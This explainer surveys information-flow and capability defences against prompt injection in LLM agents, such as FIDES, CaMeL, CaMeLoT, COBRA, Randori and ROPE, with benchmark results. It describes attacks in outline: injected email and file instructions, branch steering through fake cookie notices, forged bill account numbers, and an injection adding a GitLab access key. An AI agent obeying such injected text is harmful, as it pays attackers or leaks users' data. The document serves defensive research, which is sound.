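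In one worked example, a planner completes a task without reading any untrusted text. A user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The software hides the channel names and message text from the planner, but the planner can still see how many messages each channel contains. One channel is empty, so the planner adds Alice to it, using a variable in place of its name. Nobody can hijack this agent with an instruction in a message, although anyone who posts in the empty channel could change which channel the agent picks.

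Variables also allow a call and its arguments to have different labels. If the planner chose the call in a trusted conversation, the call is trusted even when the software fills in an argument from an untrusted email. Unlike the basic planner, a planner that uses variables can support a policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message body.

In FIDES, the planner can use the contents of a variable in two ways. It can open the variable, which brings the text into the conversation and lowers the conversation's label. Or it can query a quarantined model about the contents, and the software stores the answer in a new variable.

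### Two email tasks, call by call

Costa and colleagues compare planners using two small tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and send them to someone as a Slack message. In the other, the agent has to summarise the emails and send the summary. The test policy allows a tool call only if the model chose it using inputs from trusted sources.

| Planner | Forward the emails | Summarise and send |
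|---|---|---|
| Basic | Read the emails. Send their text. **Fails the policy.** | Read the emails. Write a summary and send it. **Fails the policy.** |
| Variables only | Read the emails into a variable. Send the variable. **Passes.** | Read the emails into a variable. Open the variable. Write a summary and send it. **Fails the policy.** |
| Variables and a quarantined model | Read the emails into a variable. Send the variable. **Passes.** | Read the emails into a variable. Ask the quarantined model for a summary, which goes into another variable. Send that variable. **Passes.** |

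The basic planner fails both times because the emails are already in the conversation when it decides to send the message. Variables solve the forwarding task, since the planner can send the emails without knowing what they contain. They are not enough for the summary, because a model has to read the emails to write it. If the planner opens the variable to read them, the emails enter its conversation, as they do with the basic planner. The quarantined model can write the summary without affecting the planner's choice.

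The summary's contents remain unprotected. One of the emails could tell the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent would send it. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but it would stop the agent from forwarding the emails, which is what the user asked for.

### Which tasks depend on the data

Both of these tasks are data-independent, meaning that the same sequence of actions works whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues formally define a task as data-independent if at least one sequence of actions, not counting queries to the model, would solve it in every state the data might be in. Otherwise the task is data-dependent, and the planner has to learn something about the data before it can choose the right calls.

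Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. Whether the agent should create an event depends on what the emails say, so no single sequence of steps works for every mailbox. FIDES can handle such cases by limiting the quarantined model to an answer such as yes or no.

The bills task is also data-dependent by this definition, because the number of payments varies. But the CaMeL-style program can still carry it out, since its loop and condition cover any number of bills. A fixed program has trouble when the data has to supply the steps themselves, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list.

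Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by hand:

| Environment | Data-independent, variables suffice | Data-independent, needs a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel agency | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Bank | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, and most of these are in the bank and Slack environments. AgentDojo is therefore a fairly favourable test for agents that plan without reading untrusted text, and these agents will probably do worse on work like the banking tasks than their overall average suggests.

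### How many tasks FIDES completes

With the policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in Costa and colleagues' tests, as the basic planner had. It also completed more of the users' tasks. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and o1:

| Environment | Share of tasks that are data-independent | Completed with GPT-4o | Completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 95.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
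| Travel agency | 90.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Bank | 56.2% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

FIDES beat the basic planner under the same checks by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1 across the four environments. The largest gain was in Slack, where the basic planner had completed only 17.1% of tasks with o1. Travel was the exception because the policies already allowed many travel tools in untrusted conversations, so hiding the data brought little benefit, and because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Most of that disadvantage disappeared with o1.

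In the bank and Slack environments, o1 completed about as many tasks as there are data-independent tasks. A better model would therefore probably help most with office and travel tasks, where o1 still completed far fewer than the number that are data-independent. Many of the failures in the bank environment happened because the policy worked as intended. Several tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but the policy blocks payments once the planner opens the file.

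The match is not exact, because the planner sometimes succeeded at a data-dependent task by luck. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening any hidden text, so the conversation stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

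Guessing affected simpler planners' results even more. A planner that had variables but no way to read their contents should have completed none of the travel tasks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, it completed 43%, sometimes by recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings. Costa and colleagues also blame lenient scoring and tasks where doing nothing counts as success. With o1, the same planner completed 2%.

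The tests without policy checks show how much protection the separation itself provides. The planner that could not open variables allowed no successful attacks, by the researchers' own count. The basic planner allowed 152. FIDES allowed 21, because it could open an untrusted variable and then keep calling tools. FIDES therefore depends on its policies for security, while the stricter planner is secure against these attacks without them because it never reads the untrusted text.

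### How much a plan can anticipate

FIDES plans one call at a time, while CaMeL writes its whole plan as a program before it starts. In AgentDojo these programs are usually short. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of 4.9 tool calls, 3.7 branches and 51.8 lines of code per program.

Foerster and colleagues then tried the method on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action. To plan in advance instead, they instructed the privileged model to write a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering a web page. During the run, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the plan's queries, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average plan grew to 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213.3 lines, and about half of its steps were for situations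 that did not arise in a given run.

With this defense, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, kept 28% of its undefended performance when it had one plan per task. It kept 57% when a task counted as complete if any of five plans worked, but reaching that figure in practice would require someone to tell which plan to use. Performance depended more on the planning model than on the model that read the screen, so better planners should improve these figures.

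Planning once also used far fewer tokens. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

A plan with more branches gives an attacker more branches to exploit. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false information leads the interpreter down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the quarantined model returned the position of the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Checking the picture against the page's underlying code stopped the attack when the banner was a simple image, but not when the banner's code also imitated a cookie notice.

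### Checking a plan before it runs

A complete plan can be inspected before any tool runs, which is impossible when the agent chooses one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic check of this kind to CaMeL. CaMeL applies its own policies to each tool call just before it runs. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps and about what must happen later.

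It expresses these rules in computation tree logic, a formal language for describing the possible futures of a system. In this notation, A means "on every path" and E means "on some path". G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". The rules below show how the symbols combine. The last two are for an agent that responds to security alerts:

| Rule | Simplified formula |
|---|---|
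| Never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient | AG(send message ⇒ recipient trusted) |
| Do not disconnect a computer before confirming that it is the right one | A[not disconnect U confirmed] |
| After opening an incident ticket, always resolve or escalate it in the end | AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate)) |

To check a plan, CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the possible moves between them. It marks each point with the tool the program calls there, the tools it has already called and the origin of each argument. CaMeLoT allows for every branch and any number of loop repetitions instead of working out which the data will produce, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Existing software called a model checker then searches the machine for a path that breaks a rule.

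Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a three-line plan. The plan reads the messages in a channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's email address, and sends Bob a direct message. Because the address comes from the quarantined model, CaMeLoT marks it as untrusted. The model checker finds that the plan reaches its last line with an untrusted recipient and returns the path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT translates the counterexample into plain language and prompts the privileged model to repair the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or reaches the repair limit.

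CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on all 97 user tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system on 22 tasks. The two systems agreed on whether to allow the plan on 59 of the remaining 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked something for a reason that only became known during the run, such as who could read a file.

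In a separate test, the researchers wrote seven rules for the security-alert agent and one unsafe plan that breaks each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL's policies cannot easily express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rules, but it doesn't measure how often real plans break them.

A plan can satisfy every security rule and still fail to do what the user asked, so CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model picks from a fixed set of rule types, such as "this action must happen" or "only these actions may change anything", and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. For 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the required actions that change something. In the other 12, a wrong rule might reject a good plan or let a bad one through.

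A check made before the run cannot use facts that the agent discovers during it. When the privileged model writes the plan, CaMeLoT has no information about who wrote a calendar event's description or who was invited to the event. It therefore treats the description as untrusted and leaves checks on permitted readers to CaMeL during the run.

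## Letting outside data decide a step

Some requests require outside text to influence what the agent does, such as creating a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting, or paying a bill saved as a text file. A planner that never reads outside text cannot do the first, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the second. To allow such tasks, designers must deliberately let some untrusted data through. They can limit how much the data can express, or require the program to explicitly mark a value as trusted.

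### One bit about a meeting

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to handle the meeting request like this:

1. The planner fetches the three emails, and the software stores them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and requires a yes or no.
3. The planner opens the variable that holds the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
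5. The planner creates the event from that variable without opening it.

The software enforces the yes-or-no restriction through constrained decoding, which prevents the quarantined model from producing any token that would break the required format. An injected instruction can still make the model give the wrong answer, but it can't make the model write an instruction to the planner.

FIDES also records the restriction in the value's label. Costa and colleagues order types of output by how much information each can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. These types form a lattice, so they combine in the same way as trust labels, and data computed from a yes-or-no answer and some free text counts as free text. A label with both trust and output type could be, for example, (untrusted, yes-or-no) or (untrusted, free text). A policy can allow sensitive actions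 after the planner has read an untrusted yes-or-no answer but forbid them after it has read untrusted free text.

The information in a choice among n options is at most log₂ n bits, so it is easy to work out how much an attacker could tell the planner:

| What the planner learns | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any of the three emails asks for a meeting | 2 | 1 bit |
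| Whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Which of the three emails ask for a meeting | 8 | 3 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | 10 billion | 33 bits |
| Free text | No fixed number | No fixed limit |

A planner that asks a yes-or-no question about every email in a large mailbox could receive enough bits in total to spell out an instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a similar design, in which developers choose the data types that may reach the privileged model from a small set that excludes free text. It also caps the length of lists so that an attacker cannot encode a message in a long series of permitted values.

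The one-bit count covers only what the planner reads. The date, time and guest list in the last step are still untrusted, and an attacker can put a lot of information into them. FIDES can pass them to the calendar because the policy in this example checks only how the planner chose the call, not what the arguments contain. So a stranger who sends a meeting request can get an event created and choose who is invited.

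The number of bits doesn't measure the stakes either. A single bit could decide something minor, such as whether an agent books a meeting, or something serious, such as whether it closes a bank account. There is also little evidence on how well the method works in practice, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests, judging that most of the tasks did not need it.

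### Endorsement

Garby and colleagues object that exceptions like these are hard to audit, because when a policy lets a small untrusted value through, someone reviewing the run cannot tell whether the developer intended that particular value to pass. In their language, LLMbda, each exception requires a command called `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

In one of their examples, an agent acknowledges an email and puts a category such as "general" in the subject line. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects and bodies. The quarantined model chose the category after reading the email, so the category is untrusted and the tool would refuse it. The program maps the model's answer to one of a short list of categories and endorses the result as trusted. An attacker can still change which category appears but cannot put their own text in the subject line.

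If the program checks that the untrusted category is on the list before endorsing it, the check depends on untrusted data. Everything the program computes inside that branch then becomes untrusted, including the category it has just endorsed. Garby and colleagues instead endorse a copy first and compare the copy with the list. The program uses the copy if it matches and otherwise goes back to the original, which is still labelled untrusted. They have not yet proved that this limits an attacker to log₂ n bits.

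An endorsement changes only the integrity half of a label. The result takes its integrity from the label the program asks for and keeps at least the confidentiality of the original:

| Label before | Label the program asks for | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| (untrusted, public) | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| (untrusted, secret) | (trusted, public) | (trusted, secret) |

Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement does not weaken LLMbda's protection of secrets. Their theorem guarantees noninterference for an observer who can see data of any integrity but is not allowed to see secrets, whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies and however often the program endorses it. The proof also works with confidentiality and integrity swapped, so a command that made secrets public would leave the integrity guarantee intact.

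The theorem does not protect the endorsed value itself, and one endorsement can lead to others. If a program runs code that a model wrote from untrusted text, the code runs with an untrusted label, and any endorsement inside it has no effect. But if the program has already endorsed that text, the code runs as trusted and can endorse any value. To prevent this, Garby and colleagues suggest a stricter command that adds a permanent tag to every value it endorses and stops the program if it tries to endorse a tagged value.

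### Steering between branches

One bit is enough to choose between two branches of a plan. An attacker who controls that bit can therefore carry out branch steering, which Foerster and colleagues demonstrated with a fake cookie notice. The stranger who sends a meeting request is a milder example. The email contains no instruction to ignore the user, and the agent follows the plan exactly.

Outside data can decide a step even when the plan is fixed. A plan maps data to a sequence of tool calls. The planner sets that mapping before the agent reads anything, but whoever writes the data still controls the input. A plan with k separate yes-or-no questions can produce up to 2ᵏ different sequences, and the agent follows the plan in all of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* allows for this in its definition of control flow integrity, which lets untrusted data select among a plan's branches but not add new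 ones.

The most harmful branch available therefore limits the damage an attacker can do. This is a serious problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since their plans contain dozens of branches and a click can do almost anything. Foerster and colleagues tried having a second model check what the quarantined model reported about the screen. They found that small changes to an advertisement's pixels could make the quarantined model return a position and an explanation that both looked legitimate. They concluded that any defence of this sort for such agents would be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

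### Giving each branch its own limits

However, a click usually causes a web request, which has a definite destination and content. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called COBRA that checks these requests. Before the agent looks at the screen, the planning model writes a plan and lists which sites, operations and values the agent may use in each branch. During the run, ordinary software compares every outgoing web request and every call to an outside tool with the limits of the current branch, and blocks any that don't fit. When the agent moves to another branch, the old branch's permissions expire.

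The researchers also built STEER-Bench, 101 tasks for testing branch steering. On the attacks that ordinary agents could also run, the attacker succeeded 94.4% of the time against a single-model agent and 89.5% against one that planned in advance without seeing the screen. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which also completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the plan-ahead agent.

The score of zero is less surprising because STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful only if the agent violates the limits on its branch, and COBRA is designed to block such violations. The score leaves out attacks that steer the agent into a branch and stay within that branch's limits.

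COBRA's protection also depends on how precisely the limits describe a site. Without an approved list of what the site can do, COBRA can't tell one operation from another and can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, an existing benchmark of attacks on web agents, Zingrillo and colleagues found that 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without the lists and none succeeded with them. In all 14, the agent performed an unauthorised operation on a site that the user had asked it to visit. In one, the user wanted to comment on an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the injected text was meant to make the agent add a key that gives access to a project.

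Some decisions depend on information that never appears in a request. For example, a plan might be to buy something if the displayed price is at most $50. If the checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review could imitate the shop's own price.

Agents that plan without seeing the screen still complete fewer tasks. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 140 of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 184.

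### Endorsement in a simulated bank

Garby and colleagues measured what endorsement adds on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using an agent they call Randori. Like CaMeL, Randori writes its plan as a program before it reads any outside data. First drafts often fail, but if the agent used error messages from runs on real data to fix them, untrusted data would influence the new plan. Randori therefore tests its drafts on invented data, where every file contains a placeholder and payments change nothing. Once a draft works, the model writes a final version for the real account, including any endorsements.

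The policies cover the most important calls. For example, the tool for sending money requires a trusted recipient. File contents are untrusted, so a plan that reads a bill from a file and pays it has to endorse the account number.

The benchmark has 16 banking tasks and 9 attacks, which make 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues ran every pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs, and ran each task three times without an attack. They also reran CaMeL with two of the models, but some of its attacked runs did not finish. The table includes only completed runs.

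| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75%) | 63% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 59% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (63%) | 60% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54%) | 56% | 0 of 432 |
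| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 71% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 72% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 41% | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL's policies stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Randori always enforced its policies and still completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

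Differences in policy complicate the comparison between the two designs. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, in less strict versions, so part of the gap may come from what the policies forbid and not from endorsement. The results are also imprecise, since running the same 16 tasks three times gives less information than running 48 different ones. With GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 56% to 94% for Randori and from about 11% to 64% for CaMeL with policies, so even these two overlap. However, Randori was at a disadvantage because the models had never seen LLMbda, the language its plans are written in, whereas they had seen a great deal of Python, which CaMeL uses.

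The runs without endorsement are better evidence of its effect because nothing else about the agent changed. Without the command, Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 runs instead of 36, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 instead of 31. Garby and colleagues trace the drop to three tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and act on it, which the policies make impossible without an endorsement. Two of the three are hard for the agent even when it can endorse data, so the full effect of forbidding endorsement may be larger than the drop measured here.

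### The same cost in a typed language

A similar drop appears in TypeGuard, a system built on quite different principles. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes the system, which is called ELBA in one version of the paper. The agent writes its programs in Haskell, a language that can check a program's types before running it.

One of their examples is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves an entry accepts only values of a "trusted" type, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create such a value. If the model makes up an entry and writes a program to save it, the program fails the type check and never runs.

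TypeGuard also lets outside data influence later steps. A program can pass what it has read to another model call, which writes the next program. The new program has to pass a check at least as strict as the previous program's, so an injected instruction can affect which permitted actions the agent takes but cannot add to them.

Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without information-flow policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with policies under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the tasks, many of which "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user to confirm such flows. With endorsement, the planning model makes a similar decision in advance, in place of the user.

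### What 47 perfect pairs can show

Most of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs did not test its labels. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks by whether a reasonable plan for the user's task could also carry out the attack. In 97 pairs, it could not. For instance, if the user wants a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment call for an attacker to exploit. Writing the plan before reading the data is normally enough to defeat these attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains the kind of call the attacker needs, and only the policies on that call's arguments can stop the attack.

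Two attacks from the easier group still succeeded against CaMeL when its policies were off. Both involved a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model handled this by writing a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every available tool. Whoever wrote the file could then make the agent do anything its tools allowed, which is the most extreme form of branch steering.

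With Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5, Randori resisted every attack in the 47 harder pairs. Garby and colleagues use the Wilson method to give a 95% confidence interval of 92.4% to 100% for the true rate of resistance. For a perfect score on n cases, the interval's lower end is n / (n + 1.96²), so 47 cases give 47 / 50.84, or 92.4%.

The interval reaches so low because 47 pairs is a small sample. If attacks succeeded on 7.6% of such pairs, a test of 47 would still find no successful attack about one time in 40. Each pair was run three times, and counting all 141 runs would raise the lower end to 97.3%. Garby and colleagues count pairs instead because repeated runs of the same attack on the same task are not independent evidence.

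Even 92.4% may be too high. The 47 pairs reuse the same 16 tasks and 9 attacks, so they are not fully independent. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the agent and adapt.

### The bill that the user asked the agent to follow

Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same pair of user task and attack, with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to read a bill in a text file and pay it. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a request for a payment to the attacker's account. Randori's plan reads the file, extracts the account number, endorses it and sends the money. The user's request required that endorsement, so the planning model wrote it before the agent had read anything from the file.

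No policy based only on these labels could have done better. The genuine account number and the forged one come from the same file and therefore have the same label, so the policy has to treat them alike. Randori blocks both payments without endorsement and allows both with it. The labels don't record whether an account belongs to the firm that the user owes. They could separate the two cases only if they recorded something more, such as whether an authenticated supplier had sent the bill.

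Garby and colleagues' stricter forms of endorsement don't help here. Limiting endorsement to a short list of values would stop both the forgery and the honest payment, because the user did not supply a list of acceptable account numbers. Forbidding a second endorsement of the same value would stop neither, because the plan endorses the number only once. In their view, trusting the file is justified because the user delegated the decision by asking the agent to pay whatever the bill requires, and the command only records that delegation.

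They also note that four separately built systems have the same kinds of failure, and take this as a sign of a general limit on information-flow defences. The failures overlap less than that suggests. CaMeL's developers did report the same document-directed payment among the attacks that succeeded, and placed it outside their threat model. But the failure that CaMeL shares with FIDES and with TACIT, a system based on the programming language Scala, is a different one. In that case, the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. The argument from identical labels supports the limit more strongly than the number of systems does, because it applies to any policy based only on where the account number came from.

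If a task needs a security-critical value that the user hasn't given and no source approved in the plan can supply, COBRA instead asks the user for it while writing the plan. To pay a bill from an unapproved source, the user would have to find the account number and type it in, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

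## Permissions that belong to a task and a person

An agent that pays bills and sends email usually holds its user's full permissions at every step, no matter who wrote the text that prompted it. Labels can stop the agent from using those permissions on untrusted data, but they cannot distinguish a genuine account number from a forged one in the same folder. Another approach is to limit permissions so that each one covers a particular task and comes from a particular person.

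### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translated users' programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
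3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had come across the name BILL entered it as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file.
6. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing records, and the compiler had that right only because it needed to save statistics. The compiler held permissions from both the user and the company but had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file, so Hardy called it a confused deputy.

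Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some people were entitled to write in SYSX. A special check for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler "switch hats" to open one file on the user's authority and another on its own. But some of the company's programs needed to switch between more than two authorities, and permissions for things other than files needed separate mechanisms.

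An agent that forwards private mail to a stranger makes a similar mistake. The stranger has no right to the mail but supplies an address, and the agent uses the user's permission to send the mail there. A command for switching between the user's permissions and the stranger's would not help much, because the model would have to choose between them after reading the stranger's email.

### A name that carries its own permission

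Hardy's preferred solution was to use capabilities. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for an operating system. Each program in their design has a list of capabilities. A capability identifies one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it, such as read it or write to it. The program refers to an object by the position of its capability in the list, so it can't refer to an object it has no right to use. If the program starts a subordinate program, the new program's list is empty, and the parent can add only capabilities from its own list.

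This works only if programs cannot forge capabilities. In the first computer system to use the design, only the operating system could change the lists. Some programming languages now provide the same protection for ordinary values. As *LACUNA* (2026) explains, such capabilities are unforgeable and spread only when one piece of code passes them to another.

If Tymshare had used capabilities, it would have given the compiler one for the statistics file, and each user would have passed the compiler another for the debugging output. Typing the name BILL would have had no effect, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one, so the compiler would not have needed to check any names.

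The same idea could apply to the agent in the bills example if the bank offered capabilities in place of a general payment tool. Before the agent started, the user could give it one capability to read the bills, one to pay the cleaning firm's known account up to a certain amount, and one to email the manager. A forger could still print a different account number on a bill, but the agent would have no capability to pay that account or to email the stranger.

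This protection requires someone to decide in advance which firms the agent may pay, so a bill from a new supplier would have to wait for the user. A capability also does not restrict why the agent uses it. If an email persuaded the agent to pay the cleaners twice, the capability would allow both payments, as long as the total stayed under the limit.

### Whose restriction a label is

A capability to read a file does not control what happens to the information afterwards. Labels address this problem, but a label that lists only the permitted readers does not record who imposed the restriction, so it does not show who could lift it. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) proposed labels made up of separate policies, each with an owner and a set of readers.

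Suppose the agent writes a paragraph using the company directory and an email from the cleaning firm. The paragraph's decentralised label might be {company: user, manager; cleaning firm: user, cleaning firm}. As before, only the user may read the paragraph, because nobody else is on every owner's list. When software combines two pieces of data, it keeps the policies of all their owners. If the same owner has a policy on both pieces, only the readers on both of that owner's lists remain.

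Each owner can add readers to its own policy but cannot change anyone else's. So for the manager to read the paragraph, the cleaning firm would have to add the manager, and the company could not do this for it. A company would probably want to own the policy on bills addressed to it. Whoever assigns the labels makes that choice, and the model records it.

*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives an example of two parties who don't trust each other. Bob prepares his tax form with a program that uses its maker's secret database. The finished form draws on both Bob's data and the database, so it carries both owners' policies. The maker can let Bob read the form by relaxing its own policy, but this gives it no right to release Bob's data.

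A program can lift an owner's restriction only if it runs with that owner's authority. In the basic model, the right to act for another principal includes all of that principal's powers. An agent with this right could lift every restriction its user had placed on private mail, and a prompt injection might cause it to do so. Myers and Liskov suggest splitting the right, for example into a right to read for someone and a right to declassify for them. A user could then give an agent only the right to read.

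### Tags and true capabilities

CaMeL's developers also use "capabilities", but they mean the source and reader tags on values, which are really labels. When the plan calls a tool, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy. Nikolaou and colleagues describe this policy as a Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

Holding a value tagged by CaMeL does not give the plan the right to do anything. If the interpreter lost a tag, the program might be able to do more, because the policy would lack the information it needed to block a call. Losing a true capability would instead reduce what the program could do. CaMeL's tags also have no owners, so they do not record whose permission is needed to add a reader.

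TACIT, the Scala system that blocked all but one of AgentDojo's attacks, uses capabilities in the original sense. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes programs in Scala 3, whose compiler works out which capabilities each value might use and rejects any program that uses an undeclared capability. A program can gain access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access after the block ends. TACIT also wraps private data so that only functions without capabilities can process it. These functions can transform the data but cannot send it anywhere.

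Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper by placing secrets in a software project and trying to get an agent to reveal them, using injected instructions in some trials and direct requests in others. In 131 trials with each of two models, no wrapped secret appeared in the agent's output. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

Outside text can still influence how a TACIT agent uses the capabilities it has. Someone also has to decide which capabilities each request needs, because a request such as "pay what is due" does not list them.

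### ROPE's rules for sensitive values

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out limits of this kind from the user's request. The system does this without capabilities, using rules that depend on the task to check where the most important values came from before each call that could do harm.

The preparation happens once for each set of tools. Someone lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with its sensitive parameters, the ones through which an attacker's value could cause harm. Each parameter gets a default rule. For their tests, Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft this table from the tools' descriptions, reviewed it themselves and then left it unchanged. The rules come from a short fixed list, given here with plain names:

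| Rule | Values it accepts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | Values in the request or the user's own account identity | A new password |
| Named source | The same, plus values from an authenticated source that the request names | A payee or an email recipient |
| Own records | Values in the request or in protected fields of the user's records | Products to buy again |
| Pinned | One value, or a short list, taken from the request | A repository that the user asks to transfer |
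| Ordinary path | Any file path outside password and system folders | Where to save a download |
| Blocked | Nothing, unless the task pins a value | An email to delete |
| Free | Anything | The wording of an email |

For each task, ROPE then works like this:

1. A language model called the router reads the request, the table, and trusted facts about the account, such as the user's contact directory. It lists the sources that the user named and changes any default rule that does not suit the task.
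2. The software fixes the resulting rules for the rest of the task. The router never sees the emails, files or web pages that the agent reads later.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software sorts the results of its tool calls by origin, without interpreting what they say.
4. When the agent proposes a call that changes something or sends data out, the software checks every sensitive parameter and blocks the call if any value breaks its rule. Calls that only read data always go through.

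Values can come from three trusted places, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors: the request and the user's identity, authenticated sources that the request names, and the user's own protected records. A source needs both a reliable identity and the user's approval. A signed advertisement has a reliable identity, but the user never asked the agent to rely on it.

The software recognises a named source by a stamp that the platform attaches, such as an email's verified sender. A file or web page usually has no such stamp, and anyone might have written part of it, so ROPE treats the whole text as untrusted even if the user named the file. An order history mixes trusted and untrusted data. The order numbers come from the platform and count as protected records, but sellers write the product descriptions.

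The final check is a text match. A value passes if it occurs whole in some text that the software has collected by the current step from a trust anchor the rule accepts. The match cannot have a letter, a digit or certain punctuation marks directly before or after it, so evil.com does not pass just because a trusted text contains notevil.com. If an argument is a list, every item has to pass, so an attacker cannot add an extra recipient to a legitimate list.

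Ma and colleagues proved that any value that passes one of the three rules based on anchors occurs in a source that the rule accepts. They also proved that rewording an injection cannot change the decision on a given value, because the software never interprets the injected text. The proofs assume that the platform's stamps are truthful and that the table includes every harmful parameter.

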